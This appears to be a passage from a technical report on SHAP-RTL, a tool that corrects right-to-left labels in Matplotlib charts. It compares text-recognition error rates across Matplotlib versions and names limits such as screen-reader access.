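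| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8 | With SHAP-RTL | Matplotlib 3.11.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.136 | 0.147 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.361 | 0.344 |

The remaining errors in Hebrew and Urdu come mainly from the recognition software, which made at least as many mistakes on larger, correctly drawn words. SHAP-RTL changes only the drawing, so the scores and the order of the words stay the same.

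The last column shows that Matplotlib largely fixed the problem in version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, so SHAP-RTL is most useful with older versions. SHAP-RTL also chooses a suitable font for each language, which Matplotlib still doesn't do. The new version breaks a common workaround that reorders the letters in advance. Matplotlib now reorders them a second time without any warning, which raises the error rate for Arabic from 0.011 to 0.839.

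The fault is in Matplotlib, so an attention chart made with the same version would have it too. SHAP-RTL keeps the charts' left-to-right layout and draws labels as images, which screen readers can't read. The study has not yet tested whether native speakers understand the corrected charts better.
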